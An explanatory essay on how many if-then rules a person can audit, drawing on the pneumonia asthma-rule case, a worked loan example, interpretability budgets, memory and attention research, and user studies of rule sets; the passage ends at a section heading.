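# How many rules a person can audit, and when a lookup table stops being an explanation

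## What does it mean to audit a set of rules?

A rule-based model is a computer program that makes decisions using if-then rules, such as "if income is below 20,000, refuse the loan". Experts can write the rules by hand, or a learning program can extract them from records of past cases. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec's *Interpretable Decision Sets* (2016) uses test problems typical of the field: diagnosing patients, identifying pupils who may drop out of school, and predicting which defendants will reoffend if released on bail. A neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, often predicts more accurately, but people can read rules. Auditing a rule-based model means reading its rules to look for mistakes, and how well that works depends a good deal on how many rules there are.

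The standard illustration comes from a 1990s study of pneumonia. A team in Pittsburgh wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, using the records of 14,199 people admitted to 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model trained on those records, including a neural network and a rule learner. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) later reported that the rule learner had found a rule that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A model that relied on this pattern to decide who could stay at home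 would have denied asthmatics the care that lowered their risk.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that doctors explained the asthma rule at the next project meeting, though people without medical training could already see it was odd. The neural network had trained on the same data, so the team assumed it contained the same error. They could have repaired that error, but they dropped the network because they had no way of knowing what similar errors it contained. They used logistic regression instead, which computes a single weighted sum of the patient's features. On one of the study's datasets, it scored 0.77 compared with the network's 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients. Asthma lowered the predicted risk in the logistic regression too, but the team could see the weight and change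 it.

Cooper and colleagues knew the general danger and stated that their models were useful only if a patient who was very unlikely to die in hospital was also very unlikely to die at home. The asthma rule identified particular patients for whom this assumption failed. People want readable rules so that they can find such failures, and writers still cite this case to justify readable rules, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) does for economists.

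Reading the rules did not catch everything, however. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a different readable model and found that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. Caruana recalls that the old rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain, so no one could have noticed that effect by reading its rules.

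### A loan model with four rules

A small invented example is enough to fix the vocabulary. A bank decides on loans from three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a steady job, whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and whether there is a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not. Its model is:

- Rule 1: if steady job = yes and missed payment = no, approve.
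- Rule 2: if missed payment = yes and guarantor = no, refuse.
- Rule 3: if guarantor = yes, approve.
- Rule 4: if steady job = no and missed payment = yes, refuse.
- Default rule: refuse everyone else.

A *condition* is one test on one feature, such as "guarantor = yes". A *rule* is one or more conditions joined by "and", plus the decision that follows when they all hold. Rule 3 has one condition and the other numbered rules have two each, for a total of seven. The four rules form a *rule set*, also called a decision set, because each applies independently of the others and their order does not matter. The *default rule* gives the decision for every case that no other rule matches.

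Three yes/no features allow eight different applicants:

| Applicant | Steady job | Missed payment | Guarantor | Matching rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | 1 and 3 (approve) | approve |
| B | yes | no | no | 1 | approve |
| C | yes | yes | yes | 3 | approve |
| D | yes | yes | no | 2 | refuse |
| E | no | yes | yes | 3 (approve), 4 (refuse) | refuse, by tie-break |
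| F | no | yes | no | 2 and 4 (refuse) | refuse |
| G | no | no | yes | 3 | approve |
| H | no | no | no | none | refuse, by default |

A *decision table* is a grid like this one, which lists combinations of conditions and the decision for each. This one is also a *lookup table* because it has a separate row for every possible case. A decision table can be shorter. For example, D and F differ only in the job and get the same decision, so one row could cover both.

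No rule other than the default matches applicant H. *Coverage* is the share of cases that match at least one rule besides the default. Here it is seven out of eight if every combination counts equally, but real applicants are not evenly spread across the combinations. If a quarter of the bank's customers are students with no job, no missed payment and no guarantor, coverage among customers is 75%, and the default decides one application in four rather than one in eight.

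Applicant E has the opposite problem, matching both Rule 3, which leads to approval, and Rule 4, which leads to refusal. *Overlap* means the cases that match two or more rules at once, here A, E and F. The matching rules agree for A and F, so the overlap does no harm. For E the bank needs a tie-break, and in this example a refusal outranks an approval. The formal definition in Lakkaraju and colleagues lets whoever builds the model choose both the default and the tie-break. In their experiments, one or the other settled between 14% and 22% of cases, so a reader who has studied only the rules may not know how those cases are decided. The pneumonia rule learner was even harder to follow. As Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) explain in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, it gave every rule a strength rating and added up the ratings on each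 side when rules conflicted, so a reader can't tell which side prevails without the ratings.

Reading the rules in a fixed order removes the conflicts. In a *rule list*, or decision list, the first rule that matches decides. With the bank's rules in the order printed, Rule 3 approves applicant E before the reader gets to Rule 4. But the reader can no longer tell what a rule does from its wording alone. Only E and F satisfy the conditions of Rule 4, and an earlier rule catches each of them, so Rule 4 never decides anything. Lakkaraju and colleagues make the same complaint about a medical rule list whose third rule predicts diabetes from body mass and age. Written out in full, that rule also requires that the patient fit neither of the two rules above it, one for lung cancer and one for depression.

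### The reviewer's tasks

"Auditing" can refer to several different jobs, and they do not get harder at the same rate as the model grows.

*Simulation* means working out the model's output for a given case by hand. For example, applicant D has a steady job, a missed payment and no guarantor. Rule 1 doesn't match because of the missed payment, Rule 3 because there is no guarantor, and Rule 4 because D has a steady job. Rule 2 matches, so the output is "refuse".

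Verification starts from a recorded decision. Suppose the file shows an approval for applicant E. Rule 3 supports it, and a hurried reviewer might sign the file after checking only that rule. But Rule 4 also matches, and under the bank's tie-break the approval is a mistake.

A rejected applicant is more likely to ask a what-if question, which researchers call a counterfactual, such as whether a guarantor would have helped. With a guarantor, D would match Rule 3 instead of Rule 2, and the bank would approve. The bank would still refuse F, because Rule 4 would still match.

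Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used these three tasks in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, an experiment on how the size and form of a rule set affect its readers. They picked tasks that people can do without outside knowledge. That is sensible in an experiment because it keeps participants' existing beliefs out of the results, but it also means that none of the three tasks would have exposed the asthma rule. A reader could simulate that rule correctly for every patient without asking whether it was safe.

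Judging whether a rule is right is a separate job that requires facts outside the model. Suppose past borrowers with guarantors repaid reliably because bank staff telephoned each guarantor every month, and the bank now plans to stop the calls. Rule 3 would fit the records but fail in use, as the asthma rule would have. Whether a rule is right can also depend on what the model is used for. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future claims would want to keep the asthma pattern because it makes the forecast of deaths more accurate, while a hospital deciding whom to admit has to remove it.

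The remaining kind of audit, the *whole-set audit*, checks what the rules do across all cases, including gaps, conflicts and wrong rules. For the bank, this means filling in all eight rows of the table above. Doing so exposes the gap at H and the conflict at E. Less obviously, it also shows that the bank could delete Rule 2 without changing a single decision, since the default refuses D anyway and Rule 4 refuses F. The finished table also shows that the bank approves anyone with at least two of the following: a steady job, no missed payment, and a guarantor. None of the four rules states this policy, and a reviewer could simulate several applicants correctly without noticing it.

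Simulation, verification and what-if questions need only the rules that bear on one case. The reader has to find those rules, but can reject a rule as soon as one condition fails, and software can do the searching. If each applicant matches two rules, a model with 5,000 rules need not be much harder to use in this way than a model with five. But a single case can match far more rules. *Ranking Rule-Based Automatic Explanations for Machine Learning Predictions on Asthma Hospital Encounters* (Zhang and Luo, 2021) describes a system that uses rules to explain another model's predictions. Among patients whom the model correctly predicted would go to hospital, and for whom the system found at least one rule, it found over 5,000 on average. Zhang and Luo had to develop a way to rank them for busy clinicians.

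Auditing a whole set of rules means checking every rule and how the rules work in combination. Rules 3 and 4 each look reasonable alone, and the problem with applicant E appears only when someone compares them. The number of such comparisons grows faster than the number of rules, but reviewing rules can still be far less work than reviewing cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of donated kidneys, proposes that clinicians audit 113 rules instead of 21,574 organs. Clinicians who did so might still not know what the 113 rules do together.

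### Simulatability, and rules that nobody can hold in view

The property that readable models should have is usually called *simulatability*, a term from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person can take a case and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. In the strictest sense, the person should be able to contemplate the entire model at once.

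Lipton noticed that a model can meet one of these two demands without meeting the other. His example is the decision tree, a branching series of questions in which each path from the top to an end point amounts to one rule. An applicant answers at most ten questions in a tree ten questions deep, yet the tree can have 1,024 end points. He therefore suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. The work per prediction matters for simulation, verification and what-if questions, while total size matters for a whole-set audit. People still confuse the two. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines simulatability as the ability to inspect the entire model at once, but tries to ensure it for ordinary decision trees by limiting their depth. This keeps each path short but limits the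 number of paths much more loosely.

Lipton concluded that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise warns that a person can't work out the decision by thought alone when there are a very large number of simple rules. The pneumonia study had already provided an example. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that the ideal model would be simple enough for a physician to calculate on a piece of paper. The rule models that Cooper and colleagues report had between 90 and 427 rules, and up to 1,040 conditions. The neural network, which the team rejected as unreadable, had about 600 weights, fewer than the number of conditions in the largest rule model.

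If the asthma rule sat in a set of that size, someone presumably found it because "has asthma" means something to a reader on its own, unlike a single weight inside a network. Lipton calls this property *decomposability*, meaning that each part of the model has an intuitive explanation. A reader can notice an alarming rule among 200 others even if nobody grasps what the 200 do together. The asthma rule, the most famous success of readable rules, is therefore good evidence for reading rules one at a time, but rather weak evidence that anyone can audit a large set as a whole.

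Caruana and colleagues ran into the same limit in their later work. They favour models that add up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. Their pneumonia model had 56 curves, few enough that they would have liked to print them all. Their model for predicting which patients would soon return to hospital had more than 4,000, so they gave up on showing them all and instead explained its predictions for three patients, using the six most important curves for each. They concede that experts cannot carefully examine every curve when a model has so many.

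Lipton calls the length of a "reasonable" time subjective, but adds that human cognition is limited enough that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. That may be precise enough for a philosopher, but not for someone who has to approve a model. Lage and colleagues use rule sets of 5 and 5,000 rules as an example of an obvious contrast, and those are only three orders of magnitude apart.

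### Interpretability budgets

One practical response is to set a number in advance. An *interpretability budget* is a cap on the rules, conditions or reading time that a model may demand of its reviewer. It can apply to several quantities, and it makes a difference which one the builder picks:

| Quantity | Loan model | Pneumonia rule models in Cooper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 4 | 90 to 427 (average 204) |
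| Conditions per rule | 1 or 2 | about 2.3 on average |
| Total conditions | 7 | 192 to 1,040 (average 475) |
| Distinct features | 3 | 35 to 44 (average 41) |

The pneumonia rules were short, but the models were hard to audit because they had so many of them. Capping only the number of conditions per rule would therefore have done little to help. If only the number of rules is capped, a learning program can meet the limit by putting more conditions into each rule. A cap on the total number of conditions is harder to evade in either way. The number of distinct features is a cruder measure, but it shows how many facts somebody has to collect about each case and how many columns a full decision table would need.

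The builder can enforce a budget as a hard limit or as a price. With a price, the learning program minimises a sum such as

errors + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the number of extra errors that the builder will accept to be rid of one rule. Lage and colleagues call such an added term a regularizer, and mention overlap between rules as another thing it can penalise. A price does not guarantee any particular size. If the data are complicated enough, the program will pay for hundreds of rules, and a reviewer with one free afternoon would do better with the hard limit. Either way, a model that is too simple may fit the data badly.

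The remaining quantity, minutes of review, comes closest to measuring a reviewer's real limit. It is also the hardest to set in advance, because it depends on the reader and the task. At thirty seconds a rule, which is fast for checking whether a rule is medically sound, reading the average pneumonia model once would take an hour and 42 minutes, without comparing any rule with another.

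## What limits a person's grasp of many conditions at once?

Researchers can use the psychology of memory and attention to argue for a cap on the size of a rule set. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, a technical report on their rule-set experiment, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) cite the famous claim that people can hold about seven items in mind, and suggest that explanations should respect some limit of this kind. They wrote that only experiments on explanations themselves could settle how long is too long, and did not claim that a rule is an item and that nobody should therefore have to review more than seven. Whether a limit of seven rules would follow depends partly on what the psychologists asked people to do.

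### Seven items, or four

The number seven comes from Miller (1956), *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, a review of other researchers' experiments. In one experiment, listeners tried to repeat lists read aloud at one item per second. They could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), about five one-syllable English words, and an intermediate number of ordinary digits.

Miller had expected a limit on information, which he measured in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so a binary digit carries one bit, a decimal digit about 3.3, and a word drawn from a list of 1,000 about ten. People can recall about seven decimal digits, or 23 bits. If that were the limit, they should have recalled 23 binary digits but only two or three words. The real difference was far smaller, so Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly fixed number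 of *chunks*, almost regardless of how much each one contains. A chunk is a group of items that a person handles as one unit because it has a familiar meaning or name. Someone learning Morse code hears each dot and dash separately, then letters, then whole words, and can remember longer messages as the chunks grow.

Sidney Smith, another psychologist, tested this by giving twenty people five or ten minutes to learn a scheme for renaming groups of binary digits. With groups of three, for example, 101 becomes 5 and 000 becomes 0, so the twelve digits 101000100111 shrink to 5047. All the schemes helped, but less than Smith had expected, apparently because people lost part of the next group while translating the last one. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic, and could repeat about 40 binary digits.

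Numbers near seven had also turned up in other experiments. Listeners could reliably tell apart about six pitches, and people could count up to five or six dots in a brief flash without error. Miller did not offer seven as a general limit on thought. He warned against treating these results as a single limit and suspected that the recurring seven was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

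Later work lowered the number. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that people who repeat a list do better than their underlying capacity because they silently rehearse and group the items. When an experiment prevents both, they remember three to five chunks, or about four on average. In one of Cowan's own experiments, adults matched rhyming pictures in a computer game while ignoring digits in their headphones. Now and then the game stopped and they typed in the digits they had just heard. They got about 3.5 right, however long the list was, compared with about 5.4 when they had been listening to the digits. Individual scores for ignored digits ranged from about two to almost six, so a cap based on the average would be wrong for many reviewers.

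Cowan also describes a visual experiment by Luck and Vogel. People saw some coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then a blank screen, then another set in which one square might have changed colour. They were nearly perfect with up to three squares, slightly worse with four, and much worse with more. When the objects were bars that differed in size, colour, orientation and whether they had a gap, people remembered all four features as easily as one. The limit was therefore on the number of objects, and each object could include several features.

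Psychologists still disagreed about whether a single limit existed. Cowan listed seven opposing views and suggested that the most common might be that every task has its own limit. He kept his estimate in a later review, *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010), which puts the limit at three to five meaningful items for young adults.

### Relating variables to each other

A person can remember several things without working out how they depend on each other. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, distinguished storing items from processing the relations between them. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and other colleagues tested how many variables people can relate. Each problem showed a bar chart of invented results beside an incomplete description, which the participant had to complete to match the chart. The 30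 participants were academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading this type of data.

Suppose a bar chart shows that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. If the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, two variables interact. If icing widens that difference, three variables interact, and the reader has to compare differences between differences. A fourth variable, such as fat content, adds another level. The researchers designed the problems so that people could not easily split them into smaller ones. They also tried to keep the amount of material constant by comparing, for example, one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same total number of bars.

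Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. They had the chart in front of them, so forgetting the data can't be the whole explanation. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes a typical comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". In it, Halford warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task, leave something out, and make the wrong decision. A reviewer who did this could approve a model after checking only part of it. In the experiment, at least, participants' confidence fell along with their accuracy, so they had some warning.

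This is one small study with an unusual task, but the participants were experts, and a loan officer or nurse would probably not do better.

### The length of the shortest formula

Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) examined why some categories are harder to learn than others. Participants saw pictures of invented amoebas that differed in three or four yes/no features, such as the size and shading of the nucleus. They first studied a screen that showed every amoeba, with the members of a "species" at the top and the rest at the bottom, for a fixed time (20 seconds for a species with four members). They then saw the amoebas one at a time and had to say which belonged to the species. Feldman tested 41 logically different types of category on 215 people.

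His measure of difficulty, *Boolean complexity*, is the length of the shortest formula that picks out exactly the members of the category. The formula may use "and", "or" and "not", and its length is the number of conditions in it, counting a condition again each time it appears. Take amoebas whose nucleus is large or small, dark or light, and round or square. There are eight possible amoebas, and each of these two species has four of them:

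| Species 1 | Species 2 |
|---|---|
| large, dark, round | large, dark, square |
| large, dark, square | large, light, round |
| small, light, round | small, dark, round |
| small, light, square | small, light, square |

Listing the four members of either species in full takes four groups of three conditions, or 12 conditions. For Species 1, the first two members differ only in shape and both shapes belong, so "large and dark" covers them both. In the same way, "small and light" covers the other two. The formula becomes:

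(large and dark) or (small and light)

That is four conditions. It can't get any shorter, because neither size nor shading means anything here without the other.

For Species 2 this method fails immediately. Any two members differ in two features, so no pair can merge. The only saving comes from sorting the members by size and writing each size once:

(large and ((dark and square) or (light and round))) or (small and ((dark and round) or (light and square)))

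This has ten conditions, only two fewer than the full list. A rule set can't be shortened even that much, because each rule joins its conditions with "and" and can't contain the inner "or". It would need four rules with three conditions each, which simply list the members, plus a default rule for the amoebas outside the species.

Feldman found that people made more mistakes as the shortest formula got longer. They also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups on the screen. Together, these effects explained about half of the variation in performance, which is a lot for such a simple measure. In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important within the restricted domain of such categories and asked how far it would extend to other kinds of learning.

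Finding the shortest formula is also computationally very hard in general, so Feldman used approximate methods. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, found shorter formulas for some of the categories. Feldman had supported his measure partly by showing that it explained a classic 1961 result on the order of difficulty of six types of three-feature category. With Vigo's corrected lengths, the measure no longer predicts that order. The broad trend across 41 types may well survive a few corrections, but the exact length of a formula is a less reliable guide to difficulty than Feldman's results suggested.

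A formula's length also depends on which words it may use. Species 2 consists of the amoebas that have an even number (zero or two) of the traits "large", "dark" and "round". That description is short, but it would be long if it could use only "and", "or" and "not". A reader who doesn't notice the even-number pattern has to memorise four cases instead of one rule.

### Searching for a combination

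A reviewer also has to find the relevant rules, and a classic experiment explains why looking for a combination is slow. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) showed six people cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. The background letters were brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition, people looked for a green T, which shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the other Ts, so they had to check both features together. In the other, they looked for either a blue letter or an S, each of which they could identify by a single feature.

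When people searched for a blue letter or an S and the card contained one, each additional letter added only about 3 milliseconds to the search. When they searched for a green T, search time rose in a straight line with the number of letters. It rose a little less than half as fast when a green T was present as when it was absent, roughly as expected if people checked the letters one by one, at about 60 milliseconds each, and stopped when they found the target. Treisman and Gelade proposed that people register single features such as colour across the whole visual field at once, but have to direct attention to one place at a time to see which features go together.

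Something similar happens with rules. Suppose a reviewer at the bank wants every rule that requires both a guarantor and a missed payment. If someone highlights "guarantor = yes", the rules that contain it will stand out, but the reviewer still has to read each one to see whether it also mentions a missed payment. The comparison is loose because words are themselves combinations of shapes, so without the highlighting even a single condition takes some reading to find. Lage and colleagues predicted from the theory that readers will slow down when the features of the case in front of them appear in many rules, since they have to scan each of those rules.

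### Does "at most seven rules" follow?

The case for a limit based on memory is strongest if we take Lipton's strictest definition literally and require a reviewer to contemplate the entire model at once. But that limit would be closer to four chunks than seven. The bank's four rules contain seven conditions, so a newcomer who had to remember each condition separately would be well over Cowan's limit.

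Reviewers can usually keep the rules in front of them, whereas people in the memory experiments had to answer after the material had gone. Cowan deliberately left out experiments in which the display stays visible during recall, since people can then report what they remember, look again, and refill their memory. A reviewer can do the same. In a simulation, the reviewer can forget each rule after checking it and needs to remember only which rules have matched so far. Those can be written down, so 700 rules demand no more memory than seven.

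Memory matters more when a reviewer has to remember one rule while reading another, for example to check whether a rule on page 2 conflicts with one on page 9. Cowan mentions a task in which people hear a series of items and compare each with the one that came a fixed number of places earlier. They have to keep updating what they remember, and the task is hard even when they go back only three places. A reviewer could avoid most of that difficulty by laying the two pages side by side.

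The second objection is that the number of chunks in a rule set depends on the reader. To a newcomer, "steady job = yes and missed payment = no" is two facts, but an experienced loan officer may think of it as one familiar type of customer. Cowan cites chess research in which experts had larger chunks than other players but could not hold more of them. Someone who knows that the bank's rules amount to approving anyone with at least two of three good signs can even remember the whole model as a single chunk. The same four rules could therefore take up one place in memory or more than four.

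Naming groups of conditions may not fix a large rule set. Smith's volunteers had trouble using new names after a few minutes' study, and a reviewer may have the same trouble with unfamiliar terms. Experiments with named concepts inside rule sets have tested this directly. Familiar chunks carry a different risk. Miller observed that eyewitnesses distort events in ways that follow from how they put them into words. A loan officer who reads two conditions as "our usual good customer" might not notice that the rule omits a third condition the bank normally requires.

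Halford's result is harder to dismiss, since his participants could see the data and still failed. But it concerns the number of interacting variables, not the number of rules. A reviewer can easily apply a rule with six conditions to one applicant by checking each condition in turn, but judging whether the rule is right can be much harder. If a guarantor matters less for people with steady jobs, and a steady job matters less after a missed payment, the reviewer has to consider all three together. The experiment suggests that even an expert would be guessing when five or six conditions all affect each other.

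The same applies to rules that overlap. The conflict over applicant E involves two rules and three features, which a person can manage. Three overlapping rules with two conditions each could involve six features, and the outcome where they overlap might depend on all six. With 200 two-condition rules that never overlap, a reader would never have to relate more than two conditions to a decision at once. A cap of seven rules would allow the three-rule model and forbid the 200-rule one, although the three-rule model may be harder to understand where its rules overlap.

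Feldman's experiment doesn't establish a maximum either. Performance got worse gradually as formulas grew, with no obvious point where people stopped coping. That supports penalizing each extra condition, as a regularizer does, but not choosing a particular cap. His participants also had to discover the pattern from examples and then remember it, while a reviewer starts with the rules already written down. The result is most relevant to a reviewer trying to work out the overall policy behind a set of rules, as with the bank's two-out-of-three policy. Treisman and Gelade's searches likewise took longer in proportion to the number of letters, without reaching a limit. At 60 milliseconds each, checking 5,000 letters would take five minutes.

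Psychological research supports a limit of roughly four on the things a person can relate to each other at once, but not a limit on how many rules a person can read in sequence. Reading 5,000 rules at thirty seconds each would take nearly 42 hours, or about a working week, but a patient reviewer could do it and might find something like the asthma rule. Extra time alone would not let that reviewer grasp in one step how six interacting features decide a case. The reviewer would have to break the problem up, for instance by writing out all 64 combinations of six yes/no features and checking them row by row.

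## What happens to readers as a rule set grows?

Even if people can read rules one after another without reaching a fixed limit, each extra rule should take time and perhaps cause mistakes. Researchers have measured both effects by asking people questions about models of different sizes. Lage and colleagues published the main experiment on rule sets in 2019. Between July and December 2018, they recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and paid them $3 each for a session of about 19 minutes.

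### Rules about aliens

Participants answered questions about a computer system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens. They had no firm beliefs about what an alien should eat, so they had to rely on the rules. Each question came with a few facts about one alien's situation (it is laughing, it is the weekend), the rules for that alien, and a dictionary that listed, for example, which foods are grains. In a typical line, an alien that was calm, or grumpy on a rainy day, wanted dairy or vegetables. Strictly, that line is two rules with the same decision, so a set of ten lines could contain more than ten rules.

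Everyone did all three of the tasks described earlier: simulation, verification and what-if questions. Separate groups of participants saw rule sets that differed in size, in the number of concepts, or in how often the facts about the alien appeared in the rules. A concept here means a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, with or without a name of its own. Lage and colleagues ran each version once with medicines and once with meals, and estimated how many seconds each change added to a correct answer:

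| Change | Range tested | Added seconds, medicines | Added seconds, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2, 5 or 10 lines | 1.2* | 1.0 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2 or 5 terms | 2.4* | 1.6 |
| One more concept | 1, 3 or 5 concepts | 6.0* | 5.9* |
| Giving the concepts names | named or unnamed | 13.0* | 7.9* |
| One more appearance of each relevant fact | 2 to 5 appearances | 1.9 | 0.9 |

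The asterisks mark effects that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For lines and terms, the paper's text gives the meals version as the significant one, but its results table shows that it was the medicines version. The estimates for the two versions are similar in any case.

Going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine seconds. One reason may be that, as Lage and colleagues explain in their technical report, each relevant condition appeared three times in the rules, however long the set was. People could skip most of the extra lines in a longer set because it had no more mentions of the facts they were looking for. When a real rule set grows, the number of rules that bear on each case often grows too. At one second per line, a set of 5,000 lines would take 83 minutes for a single alien, but that estimate extrapolates far beyond the ten lines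 tested.

Each concept appears to add much more time than a line does, at six seconds, and Lage and colleagues conclude that designers should pay more attention to concepts. But the comparison is not quite fair, because people had to work out every concept to answer the researchers' questions and could ignore many of the lines. A concept that appears only in rules irrelevant to the case might add no more time than any other line.

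The researchers expected names to help. They defined each named concept on its own line, then used the name in the rules in place of the full combination. In an earlier version of the experiment, for example, "windy" stood for "checking the news or coughing". People took 8 to 13 seconds longer with names than without. The definitions added three lines on average, which would account for about three of those seconds. Readers also had to find the definition in one place and apply it in another. Each name appeared only twice in the rules, and the next question was about a different alien, so readers had little chance to get used to it. Smith's volunteers had a similar problem with their new names for groups of digits.

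There is some evidence against inventing labels for a reader who will use them once. That evidence may not apply to a loan officer who has said "our usual good customer" for ten years. Lage and colleagues mention an experiment by Schmid and colleagues (2016), which found that recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made logic programs quicker to simulate. They suggest testing whether familiar or frequently used names would reverse their own result.

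Repeating the relevant facts in more rules made little difference. Lage and colleagues note that Lakkaraju's learning program penalises overlap between rules, a closely related property, and suggest that researchers might do better to focus on length and concepts. That may be right for answering questions about single cases quickly. But overlap can also produce conflicts like the one over applicant E, and Lage and colleagues did not ask participants to look for those.

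The kind of question mattered more than any of this. In the experiments on size, what-if questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulations, and the odds of a correct answer were only about a fifth to a quarter as high. At those odds, someone who gets 95% of simulations right would get about 80% of what-if questions right. Participants also rated what-if questions one point harder on a five-point scale, while going from two lines to ten added only 0.4 points. This makes sense if people answer a what-if question by simulating the model twice, once with the original facts and once with one fact changed.

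### Why longer sets did not cause more mistakes

None of the changes to the rule set had a significant effect on accuracy, and the estimated effects of extra lines were close to zero. I would be wary of concluding that people can check ten lines as reliably as two, because of what the researchers told participants to do and which participants they analysed.

Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people given a longer rule set could take more time. This was reasonable, since someone deciding whether to trust a model should care more about being right than being quick. But when they asked people in pilot studies to hurry or set a time limit, accuracy was much lower, because people guessed rather than let the time run out. They expect that under a time limit, longer rule sets would lead to more mistakes instead of slower answers, and a reviewer with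 one afternoon to check 400 rules has such a limit.

They also analysed only 367 of the 900 people. To be included, people had to answer three practice questions correctly, and those who failed got a second set of three. More than half failed both sets, and the researchers dropped another six people for spending over five minutes on one question. Some of those who failed were probably clicking through to collect the payment, but Lage and colleagues also think the tasks were hard for lay people because they had designed them for experts. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups. Either way, the error counts leave out many of the people most likely to make mistakes with ten lines. The remaining 367 may be a reasonable stand-in for trained reviewers, but we can learn little from them about how an ordinary customer would cope with the bank's rules.

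The same team's earlier experiment, reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), used similar aliens but only the verification task. The team recruited 600 people and kept 452 in the analysis. Each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much as in the later experiment. Accuracy also fell as sets grew from two lines to ten, though the drop was significant only for medicines after correction for multiple tests. People who checked medicines were, however, more accurate when the rules contained more concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of difficulty make people slow down and concentrate.

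The two experiments may differ because of the screening, though this is a guess. In 2018 the practice questions covered only verification, while the later ones included a what-if question, which is harder and may have removed more of the people who struggle with long rule sets. Whatever the cause, the same team found a threefold difference in the time each line added, using very similar materials, so one second per line is not a reliable constant for human reading.

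### The same number of rules in a different form

The form of a model can matter a lot even when its size stays the same. In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a rule set with 12 rules or a rule list with 11, both learned from the same medical records. In ten true-or-false questions, students read a few facts about a patient and judged whether these were enough to be certain of a particular disease. In two written questions, they described all the patients to whom the model would assign a disease.

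| | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions answered correctly | 97% | 82% |
| Average time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Correct written descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Average length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |

The students with the rule list often forgot that a rule applies only if none of the earlier ones do. Part of the gap between the two groups arises because these students had to write more. A correct description of the fifth rule, for example, has to exclude everyone who matches the first four. That is a disadvantage of rule lists, but it also means the two groups did not do equal amounts of work.

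The grading may also have been slightly too lenient toward the rule-set group. The graders wanted a correct explanation of every rule for the disease, and their published guidelines do not mention tie-breaks or the default. A student could therefore describe every rule for lung cancer correctly and still be wrong about some of the patients the model would assign it to.

Even so, readers who had studied this kind of logic and saw only 12 rules got about one description in five wrong. The two most common mistakes were explaining a single rule when several led to the same disease and leaving out a condition. Both would matter in an audit and can happen even with a small rule set.

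Decision tables may be easier still. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared tables with decision trees, ordinary if-then rules, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features in one weighted sum. Business students with no experience of any of the formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables, and voted them the easiest to use.

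In these tables each case matches exactly one entry, so there are no conflicts to resolve. On this evidence, the bank might do better to show a new reviewer the eight-row table than the four rules behind it. But the advantage may not last as models grow. Each additional yes/no feature doubles the number of combinations a full table has to cover, and the pneumonia rule models used 41 features on average.

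Researchers have also varied the size of models that are not made of rules. Lage and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on predicting house prices in which, unlike in the 2019 alien experiment, people simulated longer models less accurately than shorter ones. They also cite studies which found that larger models can be easier to understand, so the direction of the effect is not settled for every kind of model and every meaning of "understand".

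### Following one path or searching the whole tree

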